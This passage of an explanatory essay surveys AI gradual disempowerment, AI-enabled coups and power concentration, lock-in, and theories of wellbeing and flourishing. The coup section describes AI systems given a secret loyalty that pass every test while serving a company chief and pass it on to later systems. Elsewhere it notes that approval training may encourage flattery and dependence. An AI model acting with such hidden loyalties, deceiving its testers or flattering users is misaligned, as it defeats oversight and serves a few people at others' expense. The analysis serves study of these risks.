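- Interpretation. People react to what they believe is happening, as when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank. If the public blames AI for lay-offs, it matters little whether bad management caused them.
- Mobilisation and conflict. People who lose out may organise, and so may those whose living depends on AI.
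- Path dependence. Early choices can fix a course for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for railways. Whether developers release their models openly could be such a choice.
- Differences between political systems. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely.
- Attachment and reactance. Some people will bond with AI and defend it. Others will push back when they feel that it threatens their freedom, which psychologists call reactance.

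This is a fair criticism of any account in which people do nothing to resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss revolt, but according to Jedlička it does so only briefly and assumes that AI-enhanced security forces would contain it.

But several of his mechanisms could just as easily speed up the drift. Attachment gives AI companies loyal defenders, and an early choice can lock in dependence as firmly as it can lock in a safeguard. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up while staying cautious. If competition is as fierce as Kulveit and his co-authors believe, the incautious ones will pull ahead.

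Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupts them. He does not specify when each mechanism would be decisive. His critique gives reason to think an uninterrupted loss of influence is less likely, but it does not settle who would win a revolt, which depends partly on whether governments still need human soldiers.

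### Whether AI could represent people better

Another objection is that people already represent themselves rather badly. Hardly anyone reads the bills before parliament or knows which regulator to complain to. A personal AI could read the bills, find the right regulator, invest its owner's money and bargain with companies. Davidson goes further, arguing that humans are so selfish and incompetent that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

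In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes that governments require AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models, so that those firms could adapt the models to represent different users' interests. Customers would then not have to trust the developer's own version, even if developers kept their models unpublished to avoid letting anyone misuse them.

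Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replies that companies and states will have better AI representatives than individuals do. Someone who sues a large corporation today already faces a stronger legal team, but its lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. A cheap personal model would face the most powerful model the corporation could buy. The corporation's AI systems could also share information and act together, while millions of personal ones, each serving a different person, would struggle to coordinate. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, but he believes people would also need a state that aims to empower its citizens.

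A lot depends on how much extra intelligence helps in a negotiation. If a weaker AI can spot a bad deal and refuse it, the gap in intelligence may not matter much. Kulveit's group began to test this by having AI systems of different strengths bargain with each other, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

Even a good AI representative can reduce what its owner controls. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person whose AI adviser gains influence as the two interact. It defines the person's loss as the value they could have attained with no adviser minus the value they can expect with one, both judged by the goals they had at the start. Under the model's assumptions, the value that the person can guarantee through their own choices falls as the adviser's influence grows, even if their goals never change. A benevolent adviser can make up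 for this and leave the person better off overall, but the person is still less able to get what they want if the adviser turns out to be less benevolent than they thought.

### Early signs

If people are gradually losing influence without anyone intending it, we would expect officials to start approving AI recommendations without catching the errors in them. We would also expect companies that keep people in charge of decisions to fall behind those that don't, and governments that come to depend on AI revenue to spend less on citizens' schooling and health. If voters or workers reversed profitable uses of AI and the reversals lasted, that would be evidence against this gradual loss of influence.

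The best data so far concern individuals rather than institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments or take over personal decisions. Some users, for instance, asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and appeared to use them word for word.

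Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software. These figures mostly describe risk rather than harm. The team found signs that users had taken on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

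Two other results fit the argument for drift better. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Training AI to earn approval could therefore encourage dependence as well as flattery, although Sharma and colleagues note that some people may simply want to defer. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the paper suggests how the two problems connect. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams have stopped using their own judgment, a growing share of important work will no longer reflect anyone's values.

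People have also resisted AI. Jedlička lists hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and union campaigns. The most successful example is probably the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on how studios may use AI. But the writers won because the studios could not make their shows without them, as the historical premise would predict. It would be stronger evidence against the drift if workers whom AI had already replaced could win similar rules.

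## How a few people could gain lasting control

When AI replaces workers, they lose their bargaining power, but somebody still owns or commands the AI. If a small group does, it could run a country without persuading soldiers, officials or employees to cooperate. The group might reach that position through a coup or through years of ordinary business and politics, and AI might then help it stay in power far longer than any past regime.

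### What counts as extreme concentration

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) proposes a definition with three parts. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, meaning the ability to get the outcomes they favour even when others resist. They use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The resulting order sustains itself, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Concentrated control is broader, since it can arise without AI and might last only a year.

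The definition excludes much that people already object to. Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. That lets the company charge high prices, but it can't jail a customer or ignore a court. Great wealth doesn't meet the definition either. *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025) puts the combined fortune of the three richest men at about $1 trillion. But no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, so nobody can settle the important questions alone.

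Ordinary autocracy comes closest to lasting control by a few people. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and many of them have no say in what their government does, but these regimes can still fall. A successful coup in one country would not meet the definition either, because the rest of the world would still make its own decisions.

The condition about reversal is hard to apply because nobody can be sure that an order is permanent until someone has tried to overturn it. Ten years before the Soviet Union collapsed, many observers thought it would last. In practice, we have to ask whether what ended earlier regimes would still work.

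### A coup with few accomplices

Coups need the cooperation of people who can refuse to take part. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. They had tanks in the streets, but the special forces they wanted to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup failed within three days.

80,000 Hours describes how AI could remove this obstacle. First, an army hands over enough of its work to AI that the machines could hold a capital without human soldiers. Then a small group gets control of those machines. The army might train them to obey the head of state rather than the law, or hackers might take them over. The company that built them might also have given them a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in every test while serving the company's chief executive. An AI system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later systems it helps build. If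 nobody discovers the problem in time, the group can use the machines to take the capital.

Suppose a coup needs twenty unit commanders, and each has an 80 per cent chance of complying. If they decide independently, all twenty will comply only about 1 per cent of the time. Real commanders watch one another, and many join whichever side they expect to win, so a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading everyone else to stay out of it. But if copies of one AI model run all twenty units, they will probably all make the same choice. The plotters could also test a copy in private beforehand, whereas sounding out a general risks arrest.

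Mature democracies almost never have coups, and their armies still consist mostly of people. Software alone cannot hold territory, so a few people could not use AI to seize power by force until somebody builds and deploys many armed machines. That should give a country years of warning and time to require that the machines obey the law. But an arms race could push governments to deploy them before anyone had checked whom they obey.

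More speculatively, a company with vastly better AI than anyone else might take control without the army, by out-planning and out-persuading a whole government or secretly building a force of its own. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin owed his power to the party machine he controlled, and a brilliant AI in a data centre has no comparable machine until people or robots act on its advice. The government can also cut off the data centre's electricity. This is a good objection to scenarios in which a company simply outwits a state, but it is less reassuring about presidents and generals, who already hold positions of command and lack only subordinates who never refuse orders.

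### Winning power lawfully

A small group could also gain lasting control without breaking any laws. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who wrote the 80,000 Hours article, described this route in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025.

A few people could begin to gain control by using AI to turn money into work. This is hard today even for a billionaire, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and become difficult to coordinate in large numbers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI can do the work, its owner only has to pay for more computing power to run more copies. The copies earn money, which pays for further copies.

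In principle, one company or country could come to produce more than the rest of the world combined. A company that produces 1 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent, would pass half of world output in about 20 years and 99 per cent in about 40. But if the rest of the world matched the company's growth rate after five years, the company's share would stay at about 3 per cent.

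Much therefore depends on how long a lead lasts, and leads are currently short. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best public ones. That makes a lasting monopoly on AI look unlikely. But using a downloaded model as a large workforce means running millions of copies, which takes data centres. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A lead could also widen quickly if AI takes over AI research and each generation speeds up the next, though 80,000 Hours accepts that this feedback may turn out to be weak.

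In Hadshar's account, a few people could gain political control without a monopoly. In her example, the United States still holds elections and nobody loses the vote. The parties use AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the AI favours people who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and the most generous one wins. Voters are getting richer and have little reason to complain. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments and influence what people believe. Voters can still remove a government, but every candidate with a chance of winning agrees with the oligarchs on the issues they care about.

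Qureshi objected that people would distrust what an AI told them about the powerful. Hadshar partly agrees. If the AI's bias were outrageous, people might stop using it for advice, and society might avoid the worst outcomes. She worries more about a bias too mild to make people stop. Journalists and judges might have to rely on AI anyway, because events would move too fast for them to follow without it.

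A harder problem for this story is that many people would have to let it happen. Most of today's rich and powerful would lose out too, including politicians, judges and the owners of every company that fell behind. 80,000 Hours counts this among the main reasons for hope. Hadshar replies that people have often failed to act together against obvious dangers, so she does not rely on it this time. Both points are reasonable. The first few steps of her example, in which technology companies gain a lot of influence over parties and the news, seem quite likely. The last step is less likely, because the oligarchs would have to keep agreeing for decades without any of them siding with the people they had pushed aside.

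### When a government can do without its citizens' work

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that the people at the top might neglect everyone else, even with so much wealth to go round, because schools, roads and fair courts no longer pay for themselves once taxes and profits come from AI. That leaves votes and the threat of revolt as reasons to look after people. They take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

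They also answer the common objection that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well insist on human teachers, but that gives a government no financial reason to fund the school. They suggest watching governments' sources of revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil.

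An incentive to neglect people does not guarantee neglect. Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, and it shares the proceeds widely. Oman's autocratic rulers built a welfare state because they feared a revolt. In both countries people could threaten the government, even though it did not need their taxes. If elections are real, a minister who neglects unemployed voters will lose office, however little tax they pay. In a democracy, the intelligence curse makes a coup or a slow capture of politics more harmful, but it probably can't give a few people control without one of them. In an autocracy, the curse could take effect immediately.

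Drago and Laine doubt that revolts will keep working, because AI could spot plots early and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. They also describe how ancient weapons first concentrated power and then spread it. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later let states equip whole armies of foot soldiers. The biggest AI models resemble bronze, since very few organisations can afford to build them. Small models and cheap drones may be more like iron, because rebels can get them too.

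### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best data on AI and autocracy come from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats across China between 2014 and 2020 with contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition AI. They then compared each prefecture (the level of government below a province) from one quarter to the next.

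Unrest led Chinese security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its agencies' purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so the team repeated the analysis using only unrest that they could predict from the weather and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. The estimate then rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

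It was harder to find out whether police AI reduced unrest, because the police buy more of it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as though the technology causes protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places that already had a lot of police AI and in places that had little. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or competent local government.

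The estimate of a quarter is rather imprecise, and no one assigned the technology to prefectures at random. Beraja and colleagues also don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. But two other results make the study more worrying. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which is a small step towards a state with fewer people who could refuse an order. Companies that won their first security contract in a place with recent unrest had also produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. Spending on repression therefore helped to fund innovation, although economists have often expected autocracies to stifle innovation and fall behind.

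These systems helped the police find people faster, but the country was already an autocracy. The data therefore cannot show whether AI can help turn a democracy into one.

### How a regime could become permanent

Dictators have lost power because other countries invaded, their own soldiers or subjects rebelled, they died, or the next generation believed in something else. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove all of these sources of change, making it feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The paper says little about how likely this is.

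| Premise | Kind | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do every task that keeps the institution going | Technical | Robots may lag far behind software |
| Computers can preserve a detailed set of goals exactly | Technical | The goals may not fit situations that nobody foresaw |
| Developers can build AI that reliably pursues those goals | Technical | Nobody yet knows how to do this |
| The AI's goals do not drift as it learns | Technical | All the copies may share a flaw |
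| One institution or alliance dominates the world's economy and armed forces | Political | Rivals may prevent it |
| The people in charge want to make their goals permanent | Political | They may prefer to be able to change their minds |

AI could solve the problem of succession because it can be copied exactly. A king cannot choose what his grandson will believe, but a ruler with AGI could train a system to judge new cases as he would and store copies of it in many places. He could have the government start a fresh copy for every important decision, so that no earlier experience in use could have changed its judgment.

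Several copies could also vote. If each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of having drifted from its original goals, the chance that most of them have drifted is only about 1 in 100,000. Voting does not help if they all have the same flaw. For instance, every copy might reach the same unwelcome conclusion after thinking hard about ethics. To prevent this, a cautious regime could forbid that kind of thinking, or even halt technological progress so that fewer new questions arise.

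Once in charge, the institution would have to stop anyone else from building dangerous weapons or a rival power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect this to take few resources for a regime whose loyal AI systems far outnumber everybody else. That seems right if the regime already dominates the world, but reaching that position would be difficult. Other states conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, and an independent rival could do the same to a new regime. Hadshar worries that rivals might instead use AI to enforce a permanent deal in which each regime keeps its own share of the world's resources, though she isn't sure this will be technically possible.

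The last premise in the table may be the weakest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves say that few people might want an institution they could not later change. People who have just won a fight for power may want one, particularly if they expect their enemies to outlive them and undo everything.

Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* identifies lock-in as a weak point in the blogger's own case for the importance of this century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had only some informal notes by Riedel to rely on, and the 2023 paper fills in much of the technical reasoning. The claim about trillions of years is still very hard to check, but a regime could be a dystopia without lasting nearly that long. To survive for three hundred years, it would need police who never refuse orders, a dependable successor and no stronger rival. It could survive even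 if it made many mistakes in copying its founder's opinions.

### Obedient AI and the case for a central power

Much AI safety research aims to make AI reliably do what its operators want. That would prevent AI systems from taking power for themselves, but it would also help anyone who wanted to use them to take power. 80,000 Hours points out that people planning a coup may hold back if they think their AI could turn on them. Reliable obedience would remove that fear. Reliable obedience is also a premise of the lock-in argument, since a dictator can't leave his country to machines that might ignore his wishes.

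There is still reason to research how to control AI, because AI that nobody controls could disempower everyone, including a dictator. The risk of a few people seizing power depends on whom the AI obeys and which orders it refuses. An army's AI could be designed to put the law above its commander's orders, as soldiers are supposed to do, and outsiders could audit it for secret loyalties. But this would give more power to whoever writes the law and appoints the auditors. Audits could also remove a useful safeguard. Hadshar gives the example of a well-meaning company that might secretly keep the ability to switch off its models if the government used them to seize power. A good audit would find and remove that ability. Similarly, government supervision of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but one by the government easier.

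Some people would accept a strong central power anyway, and they have serious arguments. A sole developer would have no competitors and so less reason to skimp on safety. If one country held all the power, the great powers could not go to war with one another. Fewer people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons. A central power could also limit competition, as Bostrom's singleton was meant to. A ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture anyone, and could afford to make everyone rich.

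80,000 Hours replies that regulation, treaties and better safety techniques could reduce the same dangers, and that a contest to become the one central power might be the most dangerous race. Drago and Laine want to protect societies directly against AI disasters, partly because fear of such disasters leads people to call for centralisation.

The case for central power is strongest when the power is narrow. A body that can inspect data centres and shut them down could slow a dangerous race without running schools, courts and newspapers. But people would need some way to remove its leaders if they abused their position. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. If a single power ruled the whole world, no other country could step in.

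## What a flourishing future would be, and how hard it is to reach

Suppose a world government that nobody can remove keeps everyone healthy, entertained and content. Whether anything has gone wrong depends partly on what makes a life go well, and philosophers have three main answers.

### Pleasure, desires and objective goods

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of pleasant experiences and the absence of unpleasant ones. The pleasant ones include quiet enjoyment and a sense of meaning, as well as the pleasures of food and sex. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person if it never affected how their life felt.

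Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. This explains how a cold, frightening climb can be good for a mountaineer who wants to do it. What the person wants has to actually happen, so a man who wants a faithful wife is worse off if she has an affair, even if he never finds out. People sometimes want things because they don't know the facts, such as a drink they don't realize is poisonous, so many desire theorists count only the desires a person would keep if they knew the facts.

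Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. These theorists have to explain why an item belongs on the list, and why a hermit who wants no friends would be better off with some.

The three theories seldom disagree about policy today. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that money, education and health help people according to all three. But a civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between the theories. It could fill the world with "happiness machines", beings in permanent bliss with no autonomy or growth. A hedonist might think this the best possible use of resources, while an objective-list theorist might think it wasted nearly everything.

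In their capability approach, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum start from people's capabilities, which are real freedoms to do or be something worthwhile. Sen's best-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving, where neither eats but the person fasting could. The approach also explains why people with equal incomes can still be unequal, since a wheelchair user may need more money than other people to get around the same city.

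Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, emotional attachment, play and control over one's environment, which includes taking part in politics. She thinks a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and that having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. Sen declined to fix a list because he wanted people to decide what belongs on it through public discussion. A person can be free, educated and healthy but still miserable, so the capability approach works better as an account of what societies owe people than as a complete theory of wellbeing.

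### Three hard cases

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain and feel that they were making a friend or writing a great novel, without knowing they were in the tank. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them. If he is right, wellbeing depends on more than the pleasure and pain that hedonism counts.

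Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine only because they dislike giving up the life they know. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, then asking whether they would want to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. Attachment to the familiar therefore seems to explain part of Nozick's result, but not why the other half would give up the only life they knew for an unknown one.

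The citizens of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) live in the real world, but the state has designed them to fit it. It grows embryos in bottles, sorts them into castes and conditions each caste to like its work. A drug called soma deals with any remaining unhappiness. One of the rulers explains that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". By a simple desire theory, their lives go very well. Counting only informed desires may not change this verdict, because a menial worker who learned all the facts might still want to be a menial worker. A hedonist can reply that these pleasures are shallow and that better ones exist, but a better drug would meet that objection. Objective-list theorists can say that the citizens lack knowledge and love, and Nussbaum can say that they lack freedom.

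In the third case, people's desires have shrunk to fit what is available, without anyone having designed them. Sen discussed a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen argued that the women had learned to expect very little. Some may have been reluctant to complain to a stranger. In either case, using these answers to allocate medical care would have directed it to the men.

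Desire theorists can reply that the widows would probably have wanted more if they had known more was possible, and that these informed desires are the ones that count. This reply works for people whose desires would recover, but it is less convincing for Huxley's citizens, who never had any other desires.

### Contentment as evidence

A high average score for life satisfaction therefore cannot by itself rule out a dystopia. People may be content because their lives are good, because they have stopped hoping for more, or because somebody has shaped what they want, and they could give the same survey answer in each case. A society is also a dystopia if most people have no say over the long term, which questions about a person's own life don't measure. Advanced AI could make contentment easier to produce. Forethought worries that people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's,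 so that they are highly satisfied with lives far worse than they could have had.

Low scores are more informative than high ones. Misery is bad on every plausible theory, so a sharp fall in satisfaction is a reason for alarm. High scores are more informative where people can read about other ways of life, move away and vote out the government. If people with those freedoms still say they are satisfied, they are probably right.

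Discounting what people say about their own lives is dangerous, because a missionary or a revolutionary can dismiss any contentment as false and then interfere as much as he likes. When people's contentment seems suspicious, it is safer to give them more options and see what they choose. The widows needed a doctor they could afford, and nobody had to persuade them that they were unhappy.

### Surviving and flourishing

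*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) offers a simple model for comparing the risk of extinction with the risk of a future that goes badly even though everyone in it is content. The model multiplies two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing, to get the expected value of the future. Surviving is the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach.

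MacAskill counts it as a failure to survive if AI systems whose own existence has no value take over permanently, even if some people live on. A human dictatorship would normally count as survival with low flourishing. He describes his own views as close to an 80 per cent chance of survival, with the future then achieving 10 per cent of its potential.

| | Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Expected value |
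|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| The future is slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| The future is twice as good | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| The future is as good as it could be | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |

Removing all risk of catastrophe adds 0.02, while making the future as good as it could be adds 0.72, or 36 times as much. In this model, raising the lower factor to 100 per cent always adds more value. Someone who thinks that AI has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, but that survivors would get half of what is possible, should conclude that survival is the bigger problem. Most estimates of the danger are much lower. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites estimates of the risk of extinction this century of about 4 per cent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 per cent from a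 survey of superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction). It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16 per cent for all existential catastrophes.

The table compares the value of each change without accounting for how hard it would be to achieve. Doubling the value of the future might be far harder than removing a risk that engineers already understand. MacAskill sees this as the biggest weakness in his argument, and he claims only that work on survival and work on flourishing are of roughly similar priority. He thinks work on flourishing is more neglected, because almost everyone wants to avoid dying but hardly anyone worries about subtle moral mistakes a thousand years from now.

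The figure for flourishing is also an average, which can hide dystopias. Suppose that, if we survive, there is a 20 per cent chance of the best future, a 10 per cent chance of one as bad as the best is good, and a 70 per cent chance of one worth nothing. The average is 10 per cent, as before. But MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If we weight the bad future four times as heavily, the average falls to minus 20 per cent, and a higher chance of survival makes the expected value worse. MacAskill still suspects that capturing the benefits matters more, because he expects terrible futures to be rarer than missed opportunities, but if they aren't so rare, preventing dystopia comes first.

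### Why the target may be small

MacAskill's low figure for flourishing rests on a view that he and Moorhouse call "no easy eutopia". A eutopia is a future at least 90 per cent as good as the best feasible one. According to Forethought, only a narrow range of futures would achieve even half of the available value unless people made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes.

Here, a future is "half as good" as the best one if getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. The claim is therefore that the coin toss would be a better prospect than most of the futures we are likely to get. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is not intuitive, and add that a gamble can be the better prospect and still be wrong to take on other people's behalf.

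They test the claim on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They suggest several ways this future could still lose much of its potential value. People might own digital minds and treat them worse than they deserve. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs today. Or people might all live nearly identical lives. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares a world of varied, fulfilling lives with one where a designer has found the life that scores highest for wellbeing and copied it. Most people would much prefer the varied world, although the copies have more wellbeing in total.

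A single flaw can remove most of a future's value if the things that matter multiply together. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is only 0.07. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth 0.03, while the top 0.1 per cent of futures are worth at least 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that much.

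Much of this result comes from multiplying the scores. If the value of a future were instead the average of the same five scores, about 69 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as the best one in a thousand. Multiplying is plausible for some combinations, since a free life in constant agony is not half as good as an ideal life. It is less plausible for others, since a world with great happiness and little variety still seems very good. The assumption that the scores are independent is also doubtful, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle its other moral problems better than average.

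### Whether more is always better

The most extreme numbers come from scale. On some moral views, twice as many resources can always produce twice as much value. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To get close to the maximum, people would have to settle the other galaxies and use nearly all of them for whatever produced the most value per unit of resources, because most good uses would probably fall far short of the best one.

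On such views, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people will find this absurd. It seems natural to reply that value levels off, with additional happy people adding less and less after a certain point.

Forethought argues that on most versions of this reply, only a narrow range of futures would still count as mostly great. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small for the levelling off to matter. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose we score them separately, each with its own limit. If one flourishing solar system gets halfway to the limit for good, then by symmetry one solar system full of suffering gets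 halfway to the limit for bad. A civilisation spread across ten thousand billion billion solar systems would then fail to be mostly great if just one of them were terrible.

The exception is a view that subtracts the bad from the good first and then applies the limit. On that view, common-sense utopia might be worth 80 per cent of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the view implausible, partly because it implies that a slight change in the balance between huge amounts of happiness and suffering could move a future from worthless to nearly perfect.

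This is a problem, but every view has some strange consequence, and a reader may find this one easier to accept than the gamble on extinction. The choice matters a great deal for the model. If the typical future were worth 80 per cent of the best, surviving and flourishing would have equal room for improvement in MacAskill's example. But rejecting the claims about galaxies does not make a good future easy to reach, because the mistreatment of digital minds, or a world of happiness machines, could ruin a future of any size.

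### Reaching the target by agreement

People may still hit a small target if they aim at it, just as engineers build aircraft even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether people might aim at a good future and reach it.

One possibility is convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. If this were likely, even a world dictator might produce a wonderful future after enough thought and good advice. A surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this. If they were right, there would be much less reason to fear concentrated control.

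Moorhouse and MacAskill are sceptical that people's present agreement about what is valuable will last. People today agree on the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal, and the agreement may end once people have all the health and wealth they need. Most people have also done very little moral reflection, so their views may be close now even if further reflection would take them far apart.

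Past moral progress is encouraging, but much of it came from people who organised and demanded better treatment. Chickens cannot do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain. AI advisers might reason about ethics better than any human, but people may pick advisers who share their assumptions, as politicians do now.

Another hope is that people who have everything they want for themselves will spend the rest on others. So far, very rich people have done little of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

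The main argument against convergence is a dilemma. If there are objective moral facts, they may seem so alien that people don't care about them or prefer not to learn them. If there are none, people who start from different values have no particular reason to end up agreeing. Even two utilitarians who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which experiences are best. This second half is only as strong as the case that few kinds of future are nearly as good as the best. If many were, rough agreement on freedom, kindness and the prevention of suffering would be enough.

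### Reaching it by bargaining

Compromise requires much less agreement. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia near home, while a minority wants to create as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, a few people who care deeply about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so cost little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise is the most likely route to a mostly great future. It can work even if only a small minority holds the correct view, as long as that minority has something to bargain with.

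Bargaining works badly between groups that want the same things for different purposes. Two groups that each want every galaxy may do little better than divide them. People can also use threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover hands over some property. The animal lover loses either way, and if people carry out even a few such threats, the suffering could cancel much of the good that trade achieves. A majority could also ban what a minority values most.

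Concentrated control blocks this route too, because those in power may not include anyone who holds the correct view and would bargain for it. Suppose one person in a thousand holds it. The chance that a group picked at random includes at least one such person is about 1 per cent for a group of ten, but almost 100 per cent for a group of ten thousand. Real rulers aren't a random sample, and people who fight their way to power may be less likely than average to care about others. Lock-in would make the problem worse by fixing the outcome before anyone had time to reflect or trade.

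MacAskill previously thought that the future, if we survive, would achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent because of these arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent, after further analysis.

### Whose ideal, and how good a guess

The estimate is guesswork. Nobody has watched a civilisation reach the best feasible future, and the value of that future depends on unsettled questions in physics and ethics. MacAskill's figure rose roughly tenfold as he thought about it. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, the problem of low flourishing is 396 times as large as the problem of extinction if flourishing is 1 per cent, 36 times as large if it is 10 per cent, and 4 times as large if it is 50 per cent. So even if the estimate is very wrong, there can still be more room to improve flourishing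 than survival, but the size of the difference would change greatly, and that matters when deciding where to spend money.

A more troubling objection is that the model measures a future by a standard that the people in it may reject. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia could be free, happy and well informed, yet an outside observer might still conclude that they had wasted nearly everything by leaving other galaxies empty. They could reasonably reply that they don't miss them. Nobody conditioned them to be content, and they are free to choose something else, so the usual reasons for distrusting contentment don't apply.

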